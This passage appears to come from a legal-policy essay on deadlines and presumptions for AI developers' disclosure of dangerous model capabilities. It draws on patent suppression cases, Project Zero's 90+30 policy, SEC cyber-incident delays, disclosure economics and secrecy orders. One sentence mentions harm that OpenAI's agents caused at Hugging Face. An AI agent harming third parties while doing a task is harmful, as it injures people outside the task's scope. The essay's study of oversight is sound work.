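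It is harder to say whether internal research counts as exploitation. Reyna described a company as exploiting a process when it seeks payment from the public for carrying it out. On that test, a developer that used a secret model only to build a successor might not start the clock until it sold the successor. By then, it would already have used the secret model in the way that most worries Stix and colleagues. The wording of section 273 would suit a disclosure rule better, since it treats "internal commercial use" as use. Hand's reasoning also supports counting internal use, because he was concerned with competitive advantage, and a company gains one if its model speeds up its research, even before it has anything to sell.

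The exception for experiments also helps when the same work is both development and use, a difficulty that Kwon and Casper raised. The trial judge in *Metallizing* faced a similar mixture and asked which purpose was the main one. A regulator could treat a model as experimental while staff mainly test it, and as in use once they mainly rely on it for other work. Access logs would provide some of the evidence. The regulator would have to be strict about what counts as an experiment, though, because an AI company's ordinary business is research, and it could call nearly anything its staff do with a model an experiment.

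The patent clock starts only once an invention is ready for patenting, so the inventor has to know what the invention is. An AI disclosure rule that worked the same way wouldn't solve the elicitation problem, because a developer would still have a reason not to test for new capabilities.

Patent law's fixed deadline carries over to AI disclosure, and so does a penalty that doesn't depend on motive. A court needs only the dates of Meduna's first commercial use and his application, so it doesn't have to decide whether he meant to deceive anyone or how much the public missed by his silence. The one-year length carries over less well, because neither GPT-4's gap nor Mythos Preview's would have exceeded it. If a developer took the full year and its report then stayed confidential for another 18 months, the public would hear of a capability two and a half years after the developer began to profit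 from it.

### What a developer would have to lose

An inventor who keeps an invention secret for too long loses the right to patent it, but this penalty doesn't affect a developer that never wanted a patent. Harshaw had already lost its right to a patent when it won its case. If a rival patented the same method, section 273 would let the developer keep using it, provided the developer had started early enough.

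The most direct substitute would be to withdraw trade secret protection from a developer that conceals a capability past the deadline. This would hurt the developer, and it is close to what the appeals court did to Harshaw. But Burger predicted that companies without this protection would divide the knowledge among their staff, pay the few people who knew the whole secret enough to keep them loyal, and spend more on security. In an AI company, that would leave even fewer people able to judge whether a system is safe, which is what Kokotajlo fears. Withdrawing protection would also weaken the developer's legal remedies against someone who stole the model's weights.

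Lawmakers could instead make a benefit to developers conditional on timely disclosure. Government contracts are the simplest option, since an agency can refuse to buy from a company that reports late. But a developer with enough private customers could ignore that threat, and an agency that badly wanted the best model might waive the condition.

Permission to release is worth more to most developers. A regulator could block a model's release until the developer had filed its report, but the developer would then keep using the model internally, which is what the rule is meant to reveal. It would be better to block the developer's next commercial product until the developer had filed all its overdue capability reports. That would put pressure on any company that sells AI, but not on one that uses its models only internally.

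A liability shield is the closest equivalent to a patent. A developer would have some protection against lawsuits over harm a capability later caused, but only if it had reported the capability on time. The shield would be most valuable for the most dangerous capabilities, and it could cover harm from a model that was never for sale, such as the harm OpenAI's agents caused at Hugging Face. It would also give anyone harmed by an AI system a reason to find out when the developer first knew what the system could do, because proof of late reporting would remove the shield. Companies accused of infringing a patent have a similar incentive, and Thomas notes that they commonly devote considerable resources to searching for anything that invalidates it.

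The disadvantage is that the people harmed could recover less from the developer, and a developer with less to fear from lawsuits might take fewer precautions. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by limiting the shield to developers that had also followed their published safety frameworks. They would first have to make developers liable for serious harm, since a shield against weak claims would do little for developers.

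### Method and capability

A patent has to be valuable because the inventor gives up so much for it. The inventor explains in the application how to make the invention, and competitors can use that knowledge freely once the patent expires. A capability report can leave out the method, so competitors learn little more than that the capability is possible. Lawmakers therefore don't need to offer anything like 20 years of exclusive rights in return, and a smaller reward, or a legal duty to report with no reward, may be enough.

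The public also gets less from such a report, because nobody can build on a method they haven't seen. But people can use the report to prepare, and a patent would give them little help with that. A patent application for a training method has to explain how the method works, but it doesn't have to include the test scores of the strongest model trained with it. So even a developer that patented everything it could might leave the public unaware of what its best model can do.

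A patent also rewards only one inventor. In the dated example, the firm gains nothing by telling the Patent Office about a process after its rival has applied. With a dangerous capability, the second report is as important as the first, because each developer has its own safeguards, staff and chance of losing control of the model. A company that reaches a capability should therefore have to report it even if a competitor has already announced the same one.

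## How long disclosure may be delayed

Patent law gives every inventor the same one-year grace period, whatever their reason for waiting. An AI developer may have a better reason to delay disclosure, because people may need time to protect themselves before a model's capabilities become public. Lawmakers can allow for this with a fixed delay, a delay that lasts until a certain event, such as a repair, or short delays that expire unless an official renews them.

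### Fixed periods, events and renewals

A legislature that sets a fixed period chooses one limit for every developer before it knows anything about the capability. Nobody has to judge the developer's reasons for delay, and anyone who knows the starting date can work out the deadline. But a developer can still delay the event that starts the period, or use all the time allowed when it could have reported in the first week. No single length suits every case, since one flaw might take an afternoon to fix and another might take half a year.

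If a delay ends when a particular event happens, its length can vary with the case. The developer might have to report once maintainers had repaired the programs its model could break into, or once it had tested the model's safeguards. But whoever controls when the event happens can prolong the delay. Testers can always try another attack on a safeguard, so a developer that wanted more time could honestly claim that it hadn't finished testing.

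When a delay is renewable, an official decides whether to extend it, and the developer must give new reasons each time. But the official relies on the developer for most of the facts and may approve renewals out of habit, particularly if the government also benefits from the secret. The default matters a lot, because if a delay continues until the official ends it, an overworked office will prolong secrecy by failing to act.

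### Ninety days to repair a software flaw

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the vendor, meaning the company or project responsible for the software, has 90 days from the team's report to offer users a repair, called a patch. The date of the patch determines when the team publishes the technical details:

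- If the vendor issues a patch on day 47, the details come out on day 77, which gives users 30 days to install it.
- If the patch comes on day 83, the details come out on day 113.
- If the vendor misses day 90 but will have a patch by day 104, it can ask for a grace period, and the details come out on day 120.
- If no patch is coming by then, the details come out on day 90.

When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90, with a possible 3-day grace period. The vendor and the team can agree to publish sooner, but the vendor can't postpone publication on its own.

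For over a decade, researchers on Google's Project Zero team let vendors decide when flaws were disclosed, on the theory that publishing before a repair exists only helps attackers. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many repairs took more than six months and some never came. That is strong evidence against allowing a delay to last until a repair is ready. The record looks much better with deadlines. By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws that vendors had fixed or still had to fix, and it had published only 95 of them without a patch.

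These are the team's own figures, and they don't show what vendors would have done over the same years without a deadline. Some vendors also dealt with Project Zero's reports ahead of other people's, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs. Still, the deadline was evidently achievable. Since February 2015, when the team began to offer grace periods, vendors have fixed about 85% of the flaws within 90 days and another 12% in the two weeks after that.

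Google has granted longer extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases, so a vendor can't plan on getting one. The longest wait was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

Project Zero has also changed what it tells the public, and when. Until 2021 vendors had 90 days to fix a flaw, and users had no separate time to install the patch. In April 2021 the team added 30 days for users to do this, according to *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model* (Paganini, 2021). At that time it did not announce flaws that vendors were still working on. In July 2025 it began a trial of announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. These announcements name the vendor and the affected product, and give the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out (Willis, 2025).

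The trial was meant to help companies that build other people's components into their products. A chip maker may have a patch ready while the phone makers that use its chips don't know they need one. Willis accepts that early notice may bring some vendors unwelcome attention, but he calls it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because it includes no technical details.

An AI disclosure rule could copy the separation between an early notice and later details, but not the way Project Zero enforces its deadline. Project Zero can publish a flaw over the vendor's objections because it found the flaw itself. An AI developer usually discovers its own model's capabilities, and it may be the party that wants to wait. A 90-day deadline would put pressure on the developer only if someone outside the company knew about the capability. The obvious candidate is a regulator that receives a confidential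 filing.

### Four business days, and how the Attorney General can extend them

Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K gives a public company four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company can omit technical details that would hamper its response. The Department of Justice (2023) published guidelines on when its head, the Attorney General, can postpone the filing. The last column of the table shows the latest filing date for a company that would otherwise have to file on 1 March.

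| Delay | Who grants it | What justifies it | Latest filing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Attorney General | Disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety | 31 March |
| Up to 30 more days | Attorney General | The risk continues | 30 April |
| Up to 60 more days | Attorney General | Extraordinary circumstances and a continuing risk to national security | 29 June |
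| Anything longer | SEC, by a special order | The Attorney General considers further delay necessary | Whatever the SEC allows |

The company, or a government agency acting for it, sends its request to the FBI. The FBI consults other agencies and sends the department an assessment. This must all happen within the original four business days, so the department advises companies to contact the FBI before they have finished deciding whether the incident is material. A request for a second delay should arrive at least five business days before the first runs out. The department can also delay only part of a disclosure, for example by letting the company announce when an attack happened but not how. It can end a delay early if the risk passes.

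To decide whether a delay is justified, the department considers whether telling the public about the attack would be dangerous, not just whether the attack was serious. It expects that companies can usually describe an incident in terms general enough to be safe. It gives a few situations in which they might not be able to, including an attack through a flaw that nobody can yet repair and a police operation that publicity would ruin.

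Asking for a delay doesn't extend the deadline. In an answer reproduced by PwC, the SEC staff say the company must file if the Attorney General refuses the request or hasn't replied by the deadline.

Two cases show how long the process takes in practice. The telephone company AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that someone claimed to have copied its call logs, and it told the public 84 days later, on 12 July (Friedman, 2024, *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident following Justice Dept. approval*). A letter by Senator Grassley (2024) quotes AT&T's statement that the Justice Department had approved delays on 9 May and again on 5 June. The security company F5 noticed an intrusion on 9 August 2025, CyberScoop reports. According to its filing, F5 (2025) received permission to delay on 12 September, and it disclosed the intrusion in mid-October.

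F5 noticed the intruder 34 days before the Justice Department gave it permission to delay disclosure. The four-day disclosure deadline runs from when the company decides that an incident is material, so a company that takes weeks to decide gets those weeks on top of any official delay. A rule for AI that started when a developer "determined" that its model had a dangerous capability would have the same weakness. Outsiders also can't easily check how freely the department grants delays. Matthew Olsen, then its head of national security, said in June 2024 that it had granted them on a number of occasions, but he gave no figure.

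Businesses have opposed the four-day rule itself. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* collects responses from 2025 to a petition for its repeal. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association and four other associations also asked for repeal in April 2026. They want to return to the earlier practice, in which companies disclosed material incidents under general principles. CNA still described the four-day rule as current law in mid-September 2026.

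### The arithmetic of delay

AI capabilities change faster than most of what patent or securities law deals with, so the cost of a given delay is higher. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a secret kept for *T* months hides a factor of

2^(T/d).

This assumes the developer keeps improving its systems at the usual rate during the delay. By the time outsiders read about a model, the developer's newest one scores higher by that factor.

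A common measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time of this horizon at roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time. METR's own estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) range from about three months for models since 2024 to about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

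| Length of secret | Factor hidden if *d* = 4 | If *d* = 3 | If *d* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 8 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 18 months | 23 | 64 | 5.9 |

Suppose a developer has a model that can do two-hour tasks, and the length of the tasks its newest models can do doubles every four months. If it reports the model after three months, its newest system can do tasks of nearly three and a half hours. If it waits a year, its newest system can do tasks of 16 hours, or two working days.

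METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos Preview had already reached that limit. The larger factors in the table are therefore extrapolated from a trend that nobody can check properly for the strongest models. A factor of 8 also doesn't mean eight times the danger, because a model might become dangerous on passing a particular threshold, and a developer could cross it a week after its last report.

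The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a check that doesn't depend on task length. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one score, and the best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so a year's secrecy would hide nearly the whole difference between them, and three months' secrecy about a fifth of it. On this measure, a three-month delay looks fairly modest, but a year still looks very long. The lead on the index has also changed hands about every seven weeks, so a report three months late will often describe a model that a competitor has since overtaken.

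Project Zero normally publishes by day 120, and the Attorney General can postpone a company's filing by up to 120 days before any further delay needs the SEC's approval. Nobody chose either limit with AI in mind, but each allows about one doubling at the four-month rate. New York's 121-day wait for the first summary of a model's internal use also allows about one doubling, and patent law's one-year grace period allows three.

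If AI systems speed up AI research, as Stix and colleagues expect, a delay of the same length will hide more progress. A three-month delay hides growth by a factor of 2.8 at a doubling time of two months, compared with 1.7 at about four months. A regulator should therefore be able to shorten the permitted delay without a new statute.

### How late a report can be and still be useful

Defenders need to hear early enough to finish their repairs before attackers have an equivalent model. If attackers will catch up after *L* months and repairs take *R* months, the developer can wait at most *L* − *R* months. For example, if attackers need nine months and repairs take six, the developer can wait three months. Waiting five would leave users exposed for two months. Replacing weak encryption takes much longer, so for most organisations *R* is probably larger than *L*, and any delay adds to the time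 they are exposed.

A regulator needs the report within days, while it can still influence how the developer uses the model. Everyone else learned of Mythos Preview after a gap of 42 days, so an agency told after a month would have known only 12 days earlier. A deadline of four business days, like the one ARI proposes for automated research, would be soon enough if the developer could send its analysis later.

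The public and legislators can wait longer, because they mostly use a disclosure to judge how fast the field is moving and whether the law is keeping up. A one-month delay hides little, and three months is tolerable for a detailed account, especially if people already know the capability exists. After more than four months, the report describes less than half of the developer's current capability, as measured by time horizon.

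A report delayed by a year is mainly useful as evidence. A court could use it to establish what a developer knew before an accident, and researchers could use it to check whether the company's safety claims held up. But it would come too late to affect how the developer treated the model in the meantime. American classified records usually become due for release after 25 years, a delay so long that the formula gives no meaningful answer.

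### Disclosure before anyone has a defence

A short deadline may force a developer to announce a capability that nobody can defend against yet. Project Zero has faced the same complaint about software flaws for years. It replies that publishing a few unrepaired flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short run, because an attacker must usually combine several flaws, and anyone skilled enough to do that could probably have found another way in. Attackers also find many of the same flaws independently, so keeping them secret protects users less than it seems to. AI developers can duplicate each other's discoveries too, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses in cryptography.

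But the comparison with software has limits. Everyone assumes that a complicated program contains flaws, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that Android has one more. It would be a surprise to hear that a model can break a widely used kind of encryption, and attackers would learn where to look. A model that writes complete exploits also gives its users much more than one missing piece of an attack. In such cases even a short public notice could do harm, so the developer should be able to ask for a delay.

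The securities rule suggests how to grant that delay without giving up on disclosure. The developer would tell the regulator immediately, and an official would postpone only the dangerous part of the public notice. The public could still learn that a model had passed a threshold for cyberattacks, when the developer found out, and when the next decision on publication was due. Each renewal would require evidence that defenders were using the time, because if an agency couldn't name anyone working on a repair, more secrecy would protect only the developer.

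Some capabilities, such as the ability to design a new pathogen, may never have an adequate defence. If the developer could wait until a defence existed, it might never have to report. It can keep the methods secret permanently and still disclose on the ordinary schedule that its model has the capability. Governments and laboratories need to know this before they will pay for vaccines and better screening.

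## What an unexplained delay may be taken to prove

A developer that reports a capability late can claim that it had only just discovered the capability, or that it needed the time to arrange repairs. A regulator will struggle to disprove either claim because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Lawmakers can shift some of the burden of explanation to the developer by creating a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that a court draws from a proven fact unless the other side produces evidence against it.

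### The two burdens

If a sender proves that she posted a correctly addressed letter, a court will usually presume that it arrived. The addressee's task then depends on which of two burdens the presumption shifts. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to put some evidence before the court. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, which in a civil case usually means showing that something is more likely than not.

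Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (1975), a presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence, unless a federal statute provides otherwise. Under the equivalent Idaho rule, an addressee can rebut the presumption that a letter arrived with enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that it didn't. The sender then has to persuade the court that it did.

California has both kinds of presumption. Under section 604 of the California Evidence Code (1965), a court assumes the presumed fact until it hears evidence that could support the opposite finding, and then weighs the evidence as if there were no presumption. Under section 606, the party disputing the presumed fact must prove it false. Section 605 reserves this heavier burden for presumptions that serve a wider public policy, such as the stability of titles to property.

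If an unexplained delay raises a presumption that the developer knew what its model could do, it matters a great deal which burden shifts to the developer. If only the burden of producing evidence shifts, an engineer's sworn statement that nobody had noticed the capability might be enough to rebut the presumption, and the regulator would have to prove from the company's files that someone had. If the burden of persuasion shifts too, the developer loses whenever the evidence is evenly balanced.

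### Inventors who waited too long

American patent law once allowed intent to be inferred from delay alone. Before the 2011 reform, the first person to make an invention generally had the right to patent it, and the Patent Office settled rival claims in interference proceedings. The main exception, reproduced in the USPTO manual section *2138 Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)* (2024), was that the first inventor could lose to the second if he had "abandoned, suppressed, or concealed" the invention.

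In *Young v. Dworkin* (1974), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals held that anyone who alleged that the first inventor had suppressed an invention had to prove it. But if the inventor had waited unreasonably long after getting the invention to work, judges could infer that he meant to suppress it, and he then had to explain the delay.

The same Court of Customs and Patent Appeals (1976) applied this inference in *Peeler v. Miller*. Miller, who worked for the chemical company Monsanto, discovered an additive that reduced damage in hydraulic systems, and in April 1966 his superiors rated the invention ready for a patent application. Peeler and his colleagues applied for a patent on the same invention in January 1968, and Monsanto applied in April 1970. The judges found no sign that anyone at Monsanto had meant to hide the invention, but they held that a four-year delay was long enough to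 support the inference.

Monsanto blamed the delay on a backlog. Three of its patent attorneys had resigned within four months, and the man who took over their work found Miller's invention 31st in a queue of 48. The judges did not criticise him, but they blamed Monsanto for neglecting the application for two and a half years before he arrived and for not replacing the other two attorneys. Monsanto also argued that it had followed normal business practice. The judges replied that it had offered no evidence of this, and said they wouldn't accept a four-year delay as normal anyway.

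One judge, also named Miller, agreed with the result but thought the majority's reasoning went too far. He thought suppression had to be deliberate, and that a long delay only obliged the first inventor to explain the delay. He objected that, under the majority's reasoning, a company could lose its rights for employing too few attorneys.

Four years later, Baldwin (1980), in *Shindelar v. Holdeman*, applied the inference to a 29-month delay. The farm machinery company Deere had successfully tested Shindelar's hay baler in January 1973 and applied for a patent in June 1975, two days after a rival. Its attorney had been busy with other cases. Baldwin was willing to excuse about three months, one each to draft the application, prepare the drawings, and get the papers signed and filed. Deere had no adequate explanation for the other two years. But Baldwin refused to name a length of time that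 would always be unreasonable.

An inventor could excuse a delay in disclosure by showing that he had spent it improving the invention. *Robert S. Lutzker, Appellant, v. Catherine Plet, Appellee* (Archer, 1988) concerned Lutzker's device for shaping canapés, which he had working by March 1976 and first showed to the public 51 months later. In between, he prepared moulds, packaging and a recipe book. Archer ruled that preparing a product for sale did not excuse the delay, and that improvements counted only if they appeared in the patent application. Lutzker's policy of keeping the device secret until he could sell it was further evidence that he meant to conceal it.

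A first inventor who had delayed could also keep priority by resuming work before the rival's earliest date and continuing diligently. In *Paulik v. Rizkalla* (Newman, 1985), two Monsanto employees had a chemical process working by April 1971, but the company's patent staff set it aside for about four years. The staff resumed work in January or February 1975, shortly before 10 March, the earliest date their rivals could claim. The Patent Office's board refused to consider this later work. Newman disagreed, because the board's rule would leave inventors who returned to a neglected idea worse off than if they had never worked on it before. Paulik and Schultz could not rely on their 1971 date, but they could rely on the date work resumed if they had then worked diligently towards an application. Newman sent the case back for the Patent Office to decide whether they had. Lutzker could not use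 this argument, because he showed his finished device to his attorney on the day that Plet applied.

In *What Gap Gives Rise to Inference of a Breach in Peeler Diligence?*, the patent lawyers Gholz and Mandrusiak (2018) compared cases to find out how long a delay was too long.

| Delay | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | *Correge v. Murphy* | Steady work towards disclosure would have answered any inference |
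| 17 months | *Fujikawa v. Wattanasin* | No inference, because the company moved slowly but steadily towards an application |
| 21 months | *Morrison v. Lakes* | Inference of suppression, which the inventor failed to rebut |
| 29 months | *Shindelar v. Holdeman* | Suppression |
| 35 months | *Kundu v. Ragunathan* | Suppression, although the inventor had been busy seeking approval to sell the drug |

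They put the turning point at about two years. They also wanted the Patent Office to adopt a fixed period. Within that period, the accuser would have to show that the delay was too long, and afterwards the inventor would have to show that it wasn't. The office never adopted one, so inventors could not know in advance when they would have to justify a delay.

The 2011 reform made the question unnecessary for new inventions, because the Patent Office no longer has to ask who invented first. The old rule now applies only to patents and applications with at least one claim from before 16 March 2013.

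An AI rule could keep the inference and the limits on excuses, but it would need a much shorter period. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold during two years of secrecy. The old rule hurt only inventors who had a rival. As Judge Rich pointed out in *Young v. Dworkin*, Young would have received his patent if Dworkin had not claimed the same invention. An AI rule would need to apply even without a rival, because a dangerous capability needs reporting even if nobody else has it.

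### When silence gives a developer away

Under some conditions, outsiders can work out what a silent developer is hiding even if no law requires disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know more than their customers. Milgrom found that buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

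Suppose each developer has a test result that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most favourable to it. Everyone knows that it has a result, and it can prove the result at no cost. If only developers with results above 0.8 disclosed them, outsiders would estimate a silent developer's result at 0.4, the average for the rest. Every developer between 0.4 and 0.8 would then do better by disclosing. Once they had, outsiders would lower their estimate to 0.2, so those between 0.2 and 0.4 would disclose as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by disclosing.

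Unravelling stops early if disclosure harms the developer, for instance by helping rivals. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* works through the general case. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure lowers a developer's payoff by *c*, where *c* is under a half, developers hide every result below 2*c*. When *c* is 0.1, they hide the bottom fifth of results.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their company's future earnings. His answer, in the version that Smith teaches, is that outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information. A developer with a poor result can then pass for one with no result.

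Let *p* be the probability that a developer has a result, and suppose it hides any result below a threshold *t*. Outsiders then meet silence in two situations:

- The developer has no result. This has probability 1 − *p*, and the average quality of such a developer is 1/2.
- The developer has a result below *t*. This has probability *pt*, and the average result is *t*/2.

Outsiders therefore rate a silent developer at

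[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

A developer whose result is exactly *t* gains nothing either way, so this rating must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives

*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0,

and the positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

The same formulas give the chance that a silent developer is hiding something. This is *pt* divided by the total probability of silence, which simplifies to 1 − √(1 − *p*).

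| Probability that the developer has a result | It hides results below | Chance that a silent developer is hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | Nobody with a result above 0 stays silent |

In this model, outsiders must already be more than 75% sure that the developer had a result before its silence makes concealment more likely than not. The 75% figure depends on results being evenly spread, but with any spread, a court would need good evidence that the developer had something to report before it could conclude much from the silence.

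### Why a presumption needs a duty to test

A developer can influence *p* by deciding whether to test. When *p* is 0.5 and disclosure is voluntary, testing raises a developer's average rating, because the developer can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Outsiders rate developers that test at 0.59 on average, and those that don't at 0.41. If the law instead compels developers to disclose any result they have, and all of them obey, those that test are rated at 0.5 on average, the same as those that don't, because outsiders now believe that a silent developer has no result. Testing then costs money without improving the average rating, and a developer that expects a bad result is better off not testing.

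A presumption that applied only to known results would have the same effect, so it needs a separate duty to test, just as a score trigger does. That duty also brings *p* close to 1, because everyone knows the developer should have a result by a certain date. The nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) wrote in comments on a draft report for California that it expected developers to be more reluctant to skip important tests if they had to admit it publicly. CDT also wanted enough detail for independent experts to repeat the tests, since they can learn little from a summary such as "low risk" about how thorough the testing was.

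Even a list of test dates without scores would help. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a company has received information. The list should include inconclusive tests. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive. If the test shows that his product is poor, he keeps quiet, and buyers can't distinguish him from a seller whose test was inconclusive.

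### Developers that hide their strength

These models assume that everyone wants to look good. An AI developer usually wants to look capable to customers and investors, but it may want a regulator or a rival to think its model is weak. The same mathematics then applies in reverse, so a developer with a 0.5 probability of having a result hides anything above 0.59, and outsiders should suspect that a silent developer has a strong model.

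In practice that reversal works badly, because a model's weakness is hard to prove. A developer can prove that its model writes working exploits by having it produce one, but a failed attempt may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough. Developers with harmless models therefore can't easily distinguish themselves by disclosing, and the unravelling may never start. Outsiders would then have little reason to treat a silent developer as dangerous.

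A developer with several audiences may disclose selectively. Smith's lecture covers a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news from a company can provoke someone else to take an action that harms it, and in some equilibria the company discloses only moderate values. An AI developer might similarly publish results that impress customers but withhold both embarrassing results and any strong enough to bring in a regulator. A court that took silence to mean a weak model would then be wrong about the models that worry people most. The law should base the presumption on facts such as dates of use and missing reports, not on silence alone.

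### A draft presumption

A rule built on these lessons could work as follows.

- **Period.** The developer has 30 days from the first use of a model by anyone outside the team training it. By then it must run a published set of tests and send the results to the regulator in confidence. It must also keep a copy of the version in use.
- **Facts that raise the presumption.** The regulator proves that the 30 days have passed, that the version in use had a reportable capability, and that the developer did not report it. A later test of the saved copy is enough to prove the capability.
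- **What the court presumes.** The developer knew of the capability by the thirtieth day and chose not to report it.
- **Records that rebut it.** The developer can use test logs that give the version, tools and number of attempts, as well as access logs and notes of safety reviews. All of them must date from the time of the events.
- **Effect.** If the developer ran the required tests and kept the records, it only has to produce evidence that it didn't know or was already preparing a report, and the regulator must still persuade the court. If it skipped the tests or kept no records, it has to persuade the court itself. A developer that does not rebut the presumption is liable for concealment in civil proceedings.

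Thirty days is much shorter than any period in the patent cases, but a capability report takes less preparation than a patent application because it can leave out the method.

A late report would be a breach whatever the developer knew. The presumption would affect only whether the breach counted as lateness or as concealment, which should carry a heavier penalty. That answers part of Judge Miller's objection, because a developer with good records but too few staff would be liable only for being late. The rule would follow Newman, so a late report made before anyone asked for it would stop the delay from growing but would not erase the delay up to then.

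Heavier penalties do not always increase disclosure. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, modelled companies that must pay damages to people who bought their shares while the companies were withholding bad news. In his model, larger damages or a higher chance of detection sometimes lead companies to withhold more, because the prospect of compensation affects what buyers will pay for a silent company's shares. A fine paid to the state should avoid this problem.

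Suppose a developer honestly discovers a capability late. Its staff start using a model on 1 March. The developer runs the required tests, finds no ability to write working exploits, and files its results by 31 March. In September an employee finds prompts that get the model to write them, and the company reports this within days. A test of the saved copy shows that the March version already had the ability, so the presumption applies. The developer produces its March logs, which record 1,000 failed attempts with the best tools then available. The regulator would then have to prove that someone knew, and probably couldn't. If the logs instead showed 20 attempts on a version that refused dangerous requests, the developer would not have run the required tests properly and would have to persuade the court that it hadn't known.

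Elicitation keeps improving, so the presumption would apply to many honest developers. It is fair only if they can rebut it with little effort, using records they already keep.

A developer with a safety reason for silence should be able to easily avoid the presumption. Suppose its testers learn on 10 March that the model can break a widely used kind of encryption. If the developer tells the regulator by 31 March and asks to postpone the public notice, the presumption never applies. If it contacts only the people who can fix the encryption, its letters will be evidence that it meant well, but also that it knew about the capability. A court could reduce the penalty because of the developer's good intentions, but it should still find concealment, because the danger of telling the public doesn't explain why the developer didn't tell the regulator. A classification order is a different kind of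 excuse because the developer can't lift it.

A developer that waits for commercial reasons is in much the same position as Lutzker. If it says nothing until a launch in June, its marketing plans will help prove that it knew about the capability. Neither the launch nor an overworked legal department excuses the delay, and nor does the need to protect trade secrets, because it could have filed in confidence. The same applies if it planned no launch and used the model only to speed up its own research. Many developers will have both safety and commercial reasons for waiting, but the court wouldn't have to decide which mattered more, because neither justifies keeping the capability from the regulator.

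## When the state keeps a private developer's system secret

A developer under a government secrecy order isn't free to speak, so a court can't fairly treat its silence as concealment. Before excusing the silence, the court has to establish that the order exists and that officials had the power to make it. American agencies can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Work that a company does with its own staff and money falls outside that power unless a special law, a contract or the company's cooperation brings it in.

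### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government keep private inventions secret when their inventors apply for patents. If publishing an application might harm national security, the Patent Office shows it to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would do harm, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and spend up to two years in prison.

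In peacetime an order lasts one year. The office must renew it for another year whenever the agency certifies that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the act sets no limit on renewals. The number in force passed 6,000 in the early 2020s, according to Patent Office figures that the Federation of American Scientists obtained. The office issues far fewer new orders each year, so most of the total must be renewals. An order lapses unless it is renewed, which is the right default, but agencies evidently find renewals easy to get.

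The inventor can appeal the secrecy order to the Secretary of Commerce. He can also claim compensation from the agency for the damage and for any government use of the invention, and can sue if the agency offers too little. Damage is hard to prove, though, because the order stopped him from finding customers. Publicity can get an order lifted faster. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device. His university protested, and the government lifted the order within months.

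An AI developer can avoid this by not applying for a patent. Officials could use the act to keep a method secret if a company applied to patent it, but it gives them little control over news of what a model can do.

### Information that is secret from its creation

Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information is secret from the moment somebody creates it, without an official having to issue an order. This "Restricted Data", which lawyers call "born secret", covers the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The government reads the Act as covering even what a private person works out from published books, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on that.

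Restricted Data stays secret until the Department of Energy releases it, in some cases jointly with the Department of Defense. The Department of Energy must keep the category under review, but the secrecy has no expiry date. The Atomic Energy Act bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons and lets the inventor apply for an award instead.

Classification rules already affect AI developers. A company that tests whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon may produce Restricted Data in the test logs. It then can't include those logs in a public system card or send them to a state office where nobody is cleared to read them. It could still report that it ran the test and, usually, whether it found the result concerning.

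*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research. Selected agencies would gain authority to classify certain kinds of research wherever it took place, and publishing it would carry penalties like those for publishing other classified information. The paper compares chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science.

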